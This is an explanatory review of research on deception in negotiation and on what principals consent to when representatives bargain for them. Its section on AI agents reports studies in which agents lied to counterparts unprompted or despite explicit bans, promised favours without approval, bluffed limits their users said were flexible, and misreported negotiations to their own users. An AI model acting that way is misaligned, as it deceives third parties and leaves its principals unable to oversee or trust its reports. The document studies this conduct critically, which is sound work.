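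Gaspar and Schweitzer (2019) found in *Confident and Cunning* that people who were more confident in their negotiating ability were also more willing to deceive. Among 119 online participants, willingness to use eight deceptive tactics correlated at 0.30 with one measure of confidence and 0.37 with another. Among 65 business professionals the correlation was 0.42, although with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60. Results for gender differed between these small samples. Men were clearly more willing to deceive than women among the professionals, with a correlation of 0.35, but gender did not predict willingness among the online participants.

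Gaspar and Schweitzer attribute the effect to risk, because confident people think the counterpart is less likely to catch them. Among the professionals, willingness to deceive correlated at −0.59 with the perceived risk of detection, a stronger correlation than with confidence. In the van sale, somebody else does the talking, so the owner's bargaining skill is largely irrelevant. The owner's view of how likely the buyer is to discover a lie may be more important. An owner who knows that the buyer will take the van to a mechanic has a good reason to forbid a lie about the gearbox, whatever their personality.

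### Trust and idealism in Austria and Turkey

Some traits predict attitudes to deception in one country but not in another. Erkuş and Banai (2011), in *Attitudes towards questionable negotiation tactics in Turkey*, surveyed 379 public- and private-sector employees about pretending, deceiving and lying. Goelzner and colleagues asked 304 people in Austria about the same three kinds of tactic. In both countries, people with stronger idealism, the belief that one can and should avoid harming others, were less inclined to endorse any of the three.

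Austrians who trusted other people more tended to endorse pretending less, but in Turkey trust had no detectable relation to any of the tactics. Austrians who combined individualism with an acceptance of hierarchy endorsed pretending more, while those who saw others as equals but put the group first endorsed deceiving and lying less. In Turkey, individualists who saw others as equals endorsed pretending and deceiving more, but lying less. A representative therefore can't infer from the Austrian results that a Turkish owner with egalitarian and individualist values would dislike deceiving.

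These contrasts are weaker evidence than they look. With about 300 people, a correlation has to be at least roughly 0.11 in size to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between trust and pretending were −0.10 in both countries, a study of this size would detect it less than half the time in Austria and about half the time in Turkey. A significant correlation in one country but not the other could therefore arise by chance. To conclude that trust works differently in the two countries, researchers would need to test the difference between the correlations directly.

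Idealism seems to be a more dependable predictor than trust, but neither survey measured what people did in a negotiation. Idealism is also rather close to what the representative wants to predict, since believing that one should never harm others implies believing that one shouldn't harm a buyer.

### What a representative could observe

The attributes that a representative can easily see are mostly weak predictors of what a negotiator considers acceptable. Gender, approximate age and occupation may be clear from a single meeting, but gender accounts for about 2% of the variance in judgements, and there is no strong evidence that age or occupation predicts them. Finding out about negotiating experience takes a question or two, and the traits that might be more informative are harder to see.

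The representative could try to judge the owner's character from how the owner behaves, but the impression is an imperfect measure of a trait, and the trait is an imperfect predictor of acceptance. Suppose the representative's impressions correlate at 0.5 with people's scores on a trait, and the trait correlates at 0.3 with acceptance. If the impressions contain no other useful information, they will correlate with acceptance at only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. An owner who seems one standard deviation more ruthless than average would then have about a 56% chance of being more accepting than average, the same chance the representative could have inferred from the owner being a man.

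People also have reasons to conceal some of these traits. A highly manipulative owner may be very good at seeming straightforward, and someone who has just hired a representative may act tough to impress them. The representative could use a personality questionnaire instead of relying on impressions, but an owner willing to answer forty questions about their character would presumably also answer six about the van, so the representative could ask those instead.

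Seeing how someone has acted in the past is probably more useful. If an employee has watched the owner sell ten vans and volunteer every fault, that is evidence of how this owner behaves in this kind of deal. A single sale is less informative, because people may behave differently when the money or the buyer changes.

### The same person in a different deal

Hinterhuber and Khan, in *Antecedents and performance consequences of unethical negotiation behavior in sales*, treat personality as one of several causes of unethical negotiation, alongside the organisation and the context. An experiment by Sekhar and Uppal with 221 postgraduate business students in India shows why this matters for prediction. The students imagined being a supervisor negotiating with a subordinate. Sekhar and Uppal varied how far the two people's future success depended on each other (low, medium or high) and how much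 more the supervisor could earn by using inappropriate tactics (30%, 60% or 90%). For each of the nine combinations, every student rated on a six-point scale how likely they would be to use such tactics.

Larger incentives made the students more willing to use the tactics at every level of dependence, while greater dependence on the other party made them less willing. They were most willing when they could gain a lot from someone they would not need in future, as when a firm sells a van to a stranger who is about to move abroad. The same students answered for every combination, so differences in personality do not explain these changes.

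Students with high dark-core scores paid less attention to how much the two people depended on each other, particularly when the incentive was high. Many would still use the tactics against someone whose cooperation they would need later. So a long relationship with the buyer should lower the representative's estimate for most owners, but it is weaker evidence about an owner who seems ruthless and stands to gain a lot.

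The design may have exaggerated the effects. Because the students saw all nine combinations, they could easily tell what was changing and may have felt they should give different answers. A supervisor also has power over a subordinate, which the seller of a van does not have over a buyer. And the students rated inappropriate tactics as a single category, so the experiment can't show whether a large incentive makes people more tolerant of false promises or only of milder tactics.

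Relationships affect ordinary secrecy as well as deception. Volkema and colleagues cite research in which people were generally more comfortable sharing information with friends and like-minded people than with strangers. An owner may be happy for the representative to dodge a stranger's question about the lowest price, yet feel that a friend deserves a straight answer. Yang and colleagues found that the counterpart's nationality can also shift people's willingness slightly.

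A person's state of mind can change within minutes, and their willingness to deceive can change with it. In one study, Gaspar and Schweitzer gave 120 online participants a fake negotiation test and told some that they had scored higher than 97% of people, and others that they had scored higher than 47%. Those given the higher made-up score rated their willingness to deceive at 3.65 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for the others. The difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, is larger than the average gap between men and women.

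The same trick affected what people did when real money was at stake. Gaspar and Schweitzer had 201 people, mostly students, sell a used iPod over chat and keep 5% of the agreed price. The sellers knew that it had frozen twice, and the buyer, who was really a computer program, wrote, "The iPod doesn't have any problems, does it?" Half of the sellers who had received the flattering result hid the fault, compared with 35% of the others. The experiment shows that confidence affects deception, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 28 percentage points.

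The iPod experiment is unusually close to the sale of the van, since a seller with private knowledge of a fault has to answer a direct question about it. But it measured how people behaved when negotiating for themselves. Nobody asked the sellers whether they would have approved of someone else telling the lie. A confident seller may lie because they expect to get away with it, while still thinking the lie is wrong.

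Kröcher and colleagues asked 495 experienced practitioners what drives them to use ethically ambiguous tactics. The answers fell into three groups along a continuum, from rational drivers, where a negotiator weighs the advantages and disadvantages, through behavioural norms and social pressure, to emotional reactions. The combination of drivers seemed to vary with the kind of tactic.

If this is right, the same tactic may reveal different things about a negotiator on different occasions. Suppose the owner once invented a rival bid because a buyer had insulted the van. This wouldn't show that the owner had a considered policy of inventing bids, and the owner might be ashamed of it. An owner who invented one after calculating that the buyer could never check is more likely to approve of doing so again in similar circumstances. The evidence for this distinction is still tentative. Kröcher and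 colleagues describe their measure as exploratory, and people who act in anger may later persuade themselves that they had good reasons.

### Do a person's ratings stay the same?

A representative might have an old questionnaire from the owner, or remember a conversation about bluffing from last year. How useful either is depends on how stable such opinions are. Researchers could test this by giving the same people the SINS scale twice, several months apart, and correlating their answers. There is little evidence of this kind. A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that opinions are stable over time, because it is calculated from answers given on a single occasion.

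Some indirect evidence suggests that opinions last at least a few weeks. In the leasing exercise, students' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the number of tactics they used several weeks later. If their opinions had changed completely, the correlation should have been close to zero. But several weeks in one university course is a short time, and the students had little reason to change their minds. People who actually deceive someone may change theirs. Kennedy and Kray report that negotiators who deceived their counterparts were less satisfied with their deals, even when nobody detected the deception and it brought them more money.

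Suppose, for illustration, that ratings of a tactic a year apart correlate at 0.7, which would be fairly stable. An owner last year rated misrepresentation at 5 out of 7, and people in general resemble the students in the leasing exercise, with an average of 3.85 and a standard deviation of 2.15. The best guess for the owner's rating now is

3.85 + 0.7 × (5 − 3.85) = 4.66

The guess is closer to the average than last year's rating was because part of that rating was probably temporary. The typical error is 2.15 × √(1 − 0.7²) = 1.54, so the owner has about a one in three chance of now giving a rating below 4. If the same owner had rated feigned patience at 7, that chance would be under 1%, because nearly everybody accepts feigned patience and opinions about it vary less. These figures assume the ratings follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of a seven-point scale. An old questionnaire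 is therefore fairly reliable for a tactic that the owner and most other people accept, but much less so for one that divides opinion.

The calculation also covers only changes in the owner's general opinion, whereas the representative has to deal with a particular buyer and price. An owner who rated misrepresentation 5 while imagining a hard-nosed dealer may still be appalled if the representative invents a bid to get $300 more from a customer of twenty years. Another who rated it 2 in a good year may feel differently now that the firm needs the money from the van to pay its staff on Friday. In both cases, the questionnaire could have recorded the owner's opinion accurately and still mislead the representative about what the owner would accept in this sale.

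## From finding a tactic acceptable to agreeing to its use on one's behalf

Suppose the van's owner has said on a questionnaire that inventing a rival bid is fair play, but the buyer is the garage that services the firm's other vans at a discount. The owner may well forbid the invented bid, because a lie that gains $300 could lose the firm its discount. Another owner thinks lying is wrong, blushes when trying it, and hires a representative partly for that reason. This owner may be glad when the representative invents a rival bid.

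A representative who treated the questionnaire answers as consent would be wrong about both owners, in opposite directions. In a survey, such errors can cancel out. Suppose that 70 out of 100 owners find stating a false lowest price acceptable. If 14 of those 70 would refuse it in their own sale, and 14 of the other 30 would allow it, the number who consent would also be 70, but the representative would have misjudged 28 owners.

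In Mell and colleagues' comparison of negotiating in person and through an agent, each participant answered for only one of the two settings. The difference of 0.31 between the averages therefore doesn't show how many people would allow an agent more than they allow themselves, or how many would allow it less.

### What consent adds to approval

To consent, the owner has to know what the representative is going to do. The representative makes that clear by saying "I'll tell the buyer a dealer offered $10,800 this morning, though no dealer did," but not by saying "I might lean on the buyer a bit."

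The owner also consents to the tactic for one particular deal. The owner can therefore weigh things that a questionnaire leaves out, such as whether the buyer could check the story and how it would harm the firm if she did. For the same reason, the consent is narrow. If the buyer asks for the dealer's name, the representative needs a second lie, which the owner hasn't allowed. If the owner agreed believing that the buyer was a trader, and the representative later learns that she is an apprentice buying her first van, the representative should ask again.

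The owner must also have a real chance to refuse. An owner who learns about the invented bid after the buyer has paid can approve of it or regret it, but can no longer prevent it. An owner also has little real choice if the representative calls while the buyer is waiting and says the sale will collapse without a lie. If the owner doesn't answer a message asking for permission, the representative shouldn't treat the silence as agreement.

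If the representative is an AI agent, even the owner's informed consent may not be enough to permit a lie, because the company that developed the agent may forbid it to lie to counterparts, whoever asks.

Few surveys come close to measuring consent in this sense. *Negotiation tactics between companies*, a questionnaire by Krebs and Jung from the University of Siegen in Germany, describes nine examples of questionable conduct in business deals. In the first, a negotiator "acting on behalf of your party" has hated Chelsea football club since childhood but speaks enthusiastically about it to a potential partner who loves the club. Respondents say whether this is morally acceptable, and whether it should entitle the partner to cancel the contract.

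The other eight scenarios include close relatives of the deceptions in the van sale:

- a manufacturer falsely says that a competitor asked to buy the same machine that day;
- a purchaser who could pay £700,000 calls £650,000 a final offer;
- a buyer truthfully mentions a rival offer of £1,200,000, but not that the rival's machine is worse equipped and would arrive six months later.

In all eight stories, however, the deceiver is a stranger to the respondent. Only the harmless football story involves someone who acts in the respondent's name, and it ends with the contract already concluded, so respondents judge a lie that has worked. Finding a tactic morally acceptable is also different from agreeing to have it used on one's behalf.

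Krebs and Jung also have an American version of their questionnaire for lawyers, judges and professional negotiators, with baseball teams instead of football clubs. Judges are used to assessing other people's conduct, and professional negotiators are more often representatives than principals. The questionnaire would be more useful for predicting consent if business owners answered each scenario twice, once about a stranger and once about their own representative before the deal. The difference between their answers would directly measure the gap between finding a tactic acceptable and agreeing to its use on their behalf.

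### What people authorise an artificial agent to do

The closest measure is the adapted SINS inventory, which asks people how readily they would authorise each of 17 tactics. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch used it to test whether people's answers change after they negotiate with an opponent themselves. Participants imagined they had just bought software that could negotiate for them, and programmed it by rating the tactics. Each then spent ten minutes negotiating with a computer opponent over how to divide 20 items, and filled in the inventory again. Of the 290 people recruited, 225 passed the checks for attention and understanding.

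Half of the opponents were tough, demanding nearly everything at first and conceding slowly, while the fair ones offered even splits throughout. Some opponents of each kind were polite and others were rude (one answered "Your offer sucks!" with "Well, so does your face!"). Tough opponents earned 36.6 points on average, compared with 24.7 for the people facing them. Fair opponents earned 32.1, compared with 30.1 for the people facing them.

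After ten minutes of bargaining with a tough opponent, people became more willing to authorise deception by their own agent. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that those who had faced a fair opponent became less willing. Rudeness made no significant difference. None of the opponents lied or withheld information, so the participants were not simply repaying deception.

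The authorisation given to the van's representative can therefore go out of date quickly. After a morning of hard bargaining with a supplier, an owner may allow a tactic they would have refused at breakfast. It isn't obvious which answer the representative should respect, because the morning may have taught the owner something true about negotiation or may only have made them cross.

"Deception" has a broad meaning in this research. Only three of the ten items in Mell and colleagues' deception score describe misrepresentation. Another three describe withholding information, including hiding one's real bottom line, and four describe displays of anger, disgust or disappointment. A higher score could therefore come partly from people who want their agent to keep information secret, which most negotiators would not call deceptive.

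The three misrepresentation items also leave gaps. They cover lying about one's goals, exaggerating one's alternatives, and denying true information that the counterpart already has. An owner's answer to the last item would help if the buyer had noticed the gearbox slipping. But none of the 17 items is about false promises, so an owner could complete the inventory without revealing what they think of the promised door.

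Earlier research suggested that people behave more honourably when they act through a machine. Mell and colleagues cite work by de Melo and colleagues in which people who programmed an agent had it treat others more fairly than they would have done themselves. One explanation is that people who give instructions in advance think about fairness in general rather than reacting in the moment. A competing theory is that a representative distances the principal from the counterpart, which makes the counterpart's interests easier to ignore.

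The two lines of research may disagree less about people's ethics than they seem to. Both results could be right, because how much to offer and how honest to be while negotiating are separate decisions. Someone could program an agent to propose an even split and also to feign disappointment when the other side hesitates.

In their 2020 studies, Mell and colleagues found that novices were more comfortable with deception when an agent carried it out, while experienced negotiators accepted it either way. People whose past negotiations had gone badly were more willing to endorse deception, after allowing for how much experience they had.

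In USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), Gale Lucas, one of the researchers, says that inexperienced people may doubt their ability to use deceptive tactics or feel uncomfortable with them, but "they have no problem programming an agent to do that". If she is right, a novice's reluctance to bluff in person is a poor guide to what they would let a representative do. However, the studies compared people's own preferences with their instructions to a machine, and no group instructed a human. USC Viterbi's comparison to hiring a lawyer is therefore plausible, but these studies did not test it.

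Much also depends on whether the principal has to spell out the deception. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues had people delegate tasks in which cheating paid. People requested cheating more often when they could give the machine a general goal instead of precise instructions. "Get the best deal, whatever it takes" is such a goal. An owner who says it may be hoping for a lie without the discomfort of ordering one, or may not be thinking of lying at all. If the representative asks "do you mean I should invent a bid?", an owner who was hoping for a lie would have to order it explicitly, and may say no.

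### How representatives read the people behind them

Principals are somewhat more willing to leave deception to a representative, and representatives also seem more willing to deceive because they have a principal. Aaldering, Zerres and Steinel (2020) report five experiments on this effect on representatives in *Constituency Norms Facilitate Unethical Negotiation Behavior Through Moral Disengagement*. They use "constituency" to mean the people a representative negotiates for.

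In the first experiment, 173 people recruited online imagined that their team and another had come up with the same idea for an advertising campaign, and that they had to talk the other team out of it. They knew some facts that the other team didn't, which gave them an opportunity to deceive. Some were told they represented their team, and others that they were negotiating for themselves. All then rated how willing they were to use nine SINS tactics, none of which came from traditional competitive bargaining.

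The representatives averaged 3.54 and the others 3.03. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.87. The observed difference of 0.51 is about 0.4 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen representative would be more willing than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 62 times in 100. Nobody had mentioned lying, so the representatives were not following an instruction. They may have assumed that the team would want them to do whatever worked, or felt that the responsibility was no longer theirs alone.

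The second experiment included the missing instructions. Aaldering and colleagues told 171 undergraduates that the four people they represented had each left a message about how to negotiate. The researchers had written these messages, basing them on a questionnaire about whether lies are acceptable. Some messages were lenient about lying and others were strict. A control group learnt nothing about its constituents' views.

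| Messages from the four constituents | Average willingness to use unethical tactics |
|---|---|
| All strict | 2.50 |
| One lenient, three strict | 2.86 |
| No information about their views | 3.67 |
| Three lenient, one strict | 4.38 |
| All lenient | 4.50 |

Willingness rose steadily with the number of lenient messages. A single lenient message was not enough to sway a representative, although earlier research had found that a single competitive message could be. The control group's average was close to the midpoint between the strict and lenient groups, so representatives who heard nothing behaved roughly as if their constituents were evenly split. An owner who would never allow a lie therefore can't assume that a representative will know this without being told.

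These results concerned intentions, whereas the third experiment observed behaviour. In a laboratory, 109 undergraduates bargained over advertising for five cars against an opponent that was in fact a computer program. They believed they represented four people they had met in an online chat. With each offer they could send ready-made messages from eight categories. Two of these were labelled "misrepresentation" and "false promises", so nobody could pick one of those two by accident.

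Students with lenient constituents sent an average of 3.87 dishonest messages, compared with 2.79 for those with neutral constituents and 1.76 for those with strict ones. Only the difference between the lenient and strict groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish whether permission increased deception, prohibition reduced it, or both. It does show that a prohibition can fail, since students with strict constituents still sent dishonest messages.

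The last two experiments are most relevant to an owner who says "whatever it takes". Aaldering and colleagues reused the advertising scenario, with 167 undergraduates in one experiment and 322 people recruited online in the other. Some participants received mostly lenient messages about lying and some mostly strict ones. The rest received four messages that favoured competitive bargaining and did not mention lying. The table compares the groups' willingness to use unethical tactics, on a seven-point scale.

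| Comparison | 167 undergraduates | 322 online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient minus strict | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Competitive minus strict | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Lenient minus competitive | 0.24 (could be chance) | 0.19 (could be chance) |

Representatives whose constituents wanted a tough negotiator were about as willing to deceive as those whose constituents tolerated lies. The two groups may still differ slightly. When the experiments are combined, willingness to deceive is about 0.2 higher with the lenient messages, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. But a call for toughness raised willingness three-quarters of the way from its level with strict messages to its level with lenient ones.

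In both experiments, representatives were more willing to be dishonest after competitive messages than after strict ones. Aaldering and colleagues warn organisations against encouraging competition, but neither experiment had a neutral group, so the results don't show that competitive messages raised this willingness above its normal level.

The second experiment gives a rough idea of what the normal level might be. Students who received no messages scored 0.81 points higher than those who received one lenient and three strict messages, the same mix that the strict groups received in the last two experiments. If the difference was the same in those experiments, representatives with no messages would have been at least as willing to deceive as those whose constituents wanted tough bargaining, so the competitive messages would not have made representatives more willing. Messages had weaker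 effects in the last two experiments, however, and scaling the 0.81 down to reflect this puts the competitive groups about 0.2 points above representatives with no messages. The scenarios and participants differed too much for either estimate to be more than a guess, but a large effect of competitive messages looks unlikely.

So the experiments support the narrower claim that telling a representative not to lie clearly changes at least what they say they would do, while telling them to bargain hard may make little difference.

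Aaldering and colleagues attribute their results to moral disengagement, in which people free themselves from their own standards, for example by treating the responsibility as someone else's. Participants with lenient or competitive constituents agreed more strongly with statements about loosening rules, for example that rules should be flexible enough to fit the situation. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because participants rated the rules and the tactics at the same stage of the study. People who had already decided to lie could have relaxed their view of the rules to match. In the first experiment, representing a team also increased willingness to deceive with no detectable change in moral disengagement, so something else must contribute.

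A principal and a representative can together produce a lie that neither would have told alone. The principal leaves the awkward part of the negotiation to the representative, who lies for the principal's sake. The principal never consented to the lie, and each can blame the other afterwards.

### AI agents with and without permission

In several experiments from 2026, AI agents misled others without being asked to, even though an AI agent has no job to lose and no team-mates to please.

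*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which four employees leave their personal AI agents to divide up the next two weeks' work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions to keep such matters confidential. The employees ask the agents only to handle the planning and not to wait for approval. Another agent keeps asking for concrete reasons.

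An agent in this position can be honest and still keep a confidence by declining to explain itself or giving up the preferred task, but most did neither. Of 140 agents running on seven openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those misled the others. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task when her messages indicated the opposite. The other 66 presented true considerations as their real reason, which is close to paltering.

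Alice might well have consented to this. Many people would rather have a colleague believe a polite excuse than learn about the harassment, and an excuse about workload does little harm. But other conduct in the same experiment is harder to defend on her behalf. Across the nine models tested, including two commercial ones, 31 of 180 agents offered the other employee a favour, such as reviewing her work, without their own employee's approval. One agent promised access to meetings that its own employee didn't attend. This is like the van owner learning from the buyer that the firm is going to replace a door.

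An explicit ban on lying did not reduce false claims. When Taraz and colleagues told agents never to lie on Alice's behalf, 30 of 100 made false claims, compared with 28 of 100 without the instruction. The only visible change was for the worse, as the number of agents that made a false claim with no sign in their written reasoning that it was false rose from 9 to 16. The agents were capable of following a rule, since confidentiality instructions cut the share that revealed the refusal to work with Bob from 71% to 1%. All of these results come from one scenario, which the researchers designed to put honesty at a disadvantage, so the 79% figure does not estimate how often AI agents deceive in general.

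Two other studies tested what happens when people tell AI agents that they may lie. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had six leading models of late 2025 compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knew its own weaknesses, but the client didn't. When the instructions didn't mention deception, 84% to 94% of bids contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. When the instructions allowed it, 90% to 98% did, and the average number of deceptive claims per bid rose only from 3.3 to 3.6. Permission could make little difference because the agents were already lying in almost every bid. It didn't win them many contracts either, since no model won more than 12% of the time.

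Permission mattered more in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), though the experiment used a game of resources and warfare rather than a negotiation. Each turn, twenty agents announced whether they would attack and whom. The announcements proved false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. The researchers counted any mismatch between an announcement and the next move as a lie, so some of the 44% may be honest changes of plan, but it is harder to explain the rise to 65% that way.

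With permission to lie, the agents announced one target and then attacked another in 34% of announcements, up from 17%. Promising peace and then attacking stayed at or below about 2% in every condition. This is the game's nearest equivalent of a false promise, the tactic that people also tend to reject most firmly. Results from one model in one game can't show that AI agents share the human ranking of deceptions, but they suggest that a general permission to lie won't increase every kind of lie equally. A principal who gives such permission can't know in advance which lies the agent will tell.

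### When the principal stays in the conversation

If vague instructions are the problem, the obvious remedy is to keep the user involved while the agent negotiates. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested this in 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, using eight models. In some runs, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and then worked alone. In others, it could consult the user privately, and the user had to approve the final deal. A language model simulated the users.

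The involved users got deals that were 13.7% better on average, but the share of runs in which an agent showed misconduct towards the counterpart also rose, from 2.6% to 5.5%. Most of this misconduct consisted of inaccurate statements about the state of the negotiation. One agent said that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000 when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Such statements may be honest mistakes, but they still mislead the counterpart. Groundless claims of urgency rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none, which is nearly the same as the invented bid for the van.

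The agents also bluffed more about limits, presenting a flexible preference as fixed in 17.35% of runs with a user, compared with 2.92% without. One simulated user explained that a figure was a target, not a floor, and asked the agent not to invent a tougher limit in that deal. The agent still told the counterpart that the figure was "non-negotiable".

These findings don't mean that users who watch their agents want more lies, because much of the effect appeared even when the user answered every question with "I'll leave it to you". Misconduct towards the counterpart was then 3.7%, between the other two figures. Longer negotiations account for about a third of the increase. Part of the rest may be due to the design, because agents with a user had to ask for the preferences that the other agents received in writing, and so knew less at the start. Results also varied widely by model, with the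 rate rising from 3.4% to 12.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and falling from 1.4% to 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Real people may also be quicker to object than simulated ones. Pan and colleagues found almost no relation between an agent's misconduct and its payout, so misconduct doesn't explain the users' better deals.

The users' approval of the final deal was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because they could read their agent's messages to them but not its conversation with the counterpart. In about 13% of runs the agent misreported that conversation to its user, for example by saying that a seller had refused to lower the price when the seller had never said so. A van owner in this position would be agreeing to a price but not consenting to the tactics behind it, because the owner would not know what the agent had told the buyer.

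## Combining the evidence into an estimate and testing it

The van's buyer is coming tomorrow, and the representative wants to estimate how likely the owner is to consent to three tactics: lying about the lowest acceptable price, inventing a rival bid and falsely promising to replace the rear door. So far the representative has only the instruction to get the best deal, "whatever it takes", and a rough idea of what owners generally allow.

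Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that the owner would consent divided by the chance that they wouldn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up among people who would consent, divided by how often it turns up among people who wouldn't. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate.

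### An estimate for each tactic

Nobody seems to have measured how many owners would consent to their representative inventing a rival bid, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 30% would consent. Suppose also that 60% of those owners tell a representative to do "whatever it takes", and that 45% of the owners who would refuse say the same. Out of 1,000 owners, 180 of the 300 who would consent say it, as do 315 of the 700 who would refuse. So 180 of the 495 owners who say it, or 36%, would consent. In odds, this is 3/7 × 60/45 = 4/7.

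The instruction raises the estimate by only six points because owners who would refuse give it almost as often. In Aaldering and colleagues' experiments, representatives reacted to a call for toughness much as they did to leniency about lying. If the numbers here are roughly right, those representatives inferred far too much from the call for toughness.

A direct question gives stronger evidence. Suppose the representative asks whether the owner minds invented offers in general, and the owner says "no, go ahead". If 72% of owners who would consent give this answer and 8% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 9. This raises the base rate of 30% to 79% (odds of 27/7). Starting from the 36% instead gives 84%, but that is right only if "whatever it takes" still adds information once the owner has answered the question. It probably adds very little, so 79% is the safer figure. About one in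 five owners who gave this answer would still refuse to have a bid invented for this buyer.

The table uses the same two ratios for all three tactics. The base rates are again invented, but their order fits the surveys, in which people tend to accept bluffs more readily than false promises.

| Tactic | Base rate | After "whatever it takes" | After "no, go ahead", without the earlier instruction |
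|---|---|---|---|
| False lowest price | 70% | 76% | 95% |
| Invented rival bid | 30% | 36% | 79% |
| False promise of repair | 5% | 7% | 32% |

The last figure reflects the fact that when very few people would truly consent, most of those who seem to agree have misunderstood. An owner who hears "shall I promise her the door?" may well say yes and intend to replace the door.

These results depend heavily on the base rate. The direct answer raises the estimate to 69% if 20% of owners would consent to an invented bid, and to 86% if 40% would.

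### Counting the same evidence twice

The representative may also know the owner's country and occupation and have an impression of their personality. Suppose each is twice as common among owners who would consent to an invented bid as among those who would not. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises the estimate from 30% to 77%.

That multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent within each group, meaning that once we know whether an owner would consent, knowing one clue doesn't help us predict the others. But an owner might seem ruthless because they spent twenty years in a trade where everyone talks that way, and they might have entered that trade because it is common where they grew up. If the occupation and the apparent ruthlessness add no information beyond the country, the correct combined ratio is 2 and the estimate is 46%. The truth is probably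 between 46% and 77%, but a representative who multiplies will always get the top of that range. A ratio of 2 is also generous, because countries overlap a lot and traits correlate only weakly with acceptance.

The remedy is to check what each clue adds to the clues already used. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or Spurious Cue?*, tested country this way, using survey records from China, France, Great Britain, Italy, Jordan and the United States. They predicted people's answers from their other answers, then checked whether adding country improved the prediction. They kept seven questions for which it clearly did, on subjects such as unwelcome neighbours and signing petitions.

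Five language models then received ten answers from each of 72 people and predicted their answers to the seven questions. Adding each person's true country to the input reduced the models' error by 0.040, on a scale where the worst possible error is 2. About half of that improvement came from a single question about neighbours. Country was known to help predict answers to these seven questions, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. Nobody seems to have run the same test for deception in negotiation, which would compare predictions based on an owner's ratings of other tactics with predictions based on those ratings plus the owner's nationality.

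### How to test the estimates

To test the estimates properly, researchers could recruit several hundred owners who are about to sell something through a representative. For each tactic, the owner would read the exact words the representative proposes to use, with a description of the buyer and the likely gain, and say privately whether the representative may use those words. Predictors, who might be brokers, statistical models or AI agents, would then estimate the probability that each owner allowed each tactic, using some background on the owner but without seeing the answers.

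Researchers should vary how much information the predictors get. If a predictor does as well with only the owner's country as with a full questionnaire, the questionnaire has added nothing. Researchers should also ask some owners the same questions again a week later. If owners give the same answer only 85% of the time, researchers shouldn't expect any predictor to do much better than that.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to score the results. Suppose 15% of owners would let the representative deny the gearbox fault. Someone who always guesses "no" would be right 85% of the time without knowing anything about the individual owners. The Brier score is a better measure. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of consent and what happened, with consent counted as 1 and refusal as 0. Lower scores are better.

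The table compares four predictors for 1,000 owners, 150 of whom would consent. Two of them can pick out a group of 200 that includes 90 of the 150.

| Forecast | Right if forced to say yes or no | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 85% | 0.150 |
| 15% for everyone | 85% | 0.128 |
| 45% for the 200 owners, 7.5% for the rest | 85% | 0.105 |
| 80% for the 200 owners, 2% for the rest | 83% | 0.132 |

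A forecast is calibrated if events given a probability of 45% happen about 45% of the time. The predictor that gives everyone 15% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between owners. The one that gives 45% and 7.5% is calibrated and informative, although its accuracy is no higher. The last predictor identifies the same group of more tolerant owners, but it is overconfident, so it scores worse than quoting the base rate.

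Results should also be reported separately for each tactic. A predictor could do well overall just by rating lies about an owner's lowest price as more acceptable than false promises, without distinguishing one owner from another. Reporting each tactic separately requires a large sample. If 5% of owners would allow a false promise, a study of 300 owners would include only about 15 of them.

### Relatives who predict patients' choices

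No such test exists for negotiators, but medical researchers have run a very similar one for decades. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would want. To find out how accurately relatives answer, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to patients, ask which treatments they would accept, and have their relatives guess the answers.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who decide on a patient's behalf). The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who hadn't.

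Later work gives a similar average but shows that agreement depends heavily on the question. In the studies covered by *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71% and the range was 33% to 100%. One study found agreement of 17% to 97%, depending on the scenario. The evidence on prior discussion is also less clear than the 2006 review suggests, since one of these studies, with 50 pairs, found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. A representative who once had a long talk with the owner about "how we do business" could likewise easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

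High agreement can also mean very little. Another study called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, this one about strokes, asked 200 pairs about four decisions. In the first, on whether to have a clot-dissolving drug, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right more often than the relatives. On the next two decisions, always giving the majority's answer would have been right 90.5% and 78.5% of the time, compared with 87% and 74% for the relatives.

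The researchers therefore also calculated kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

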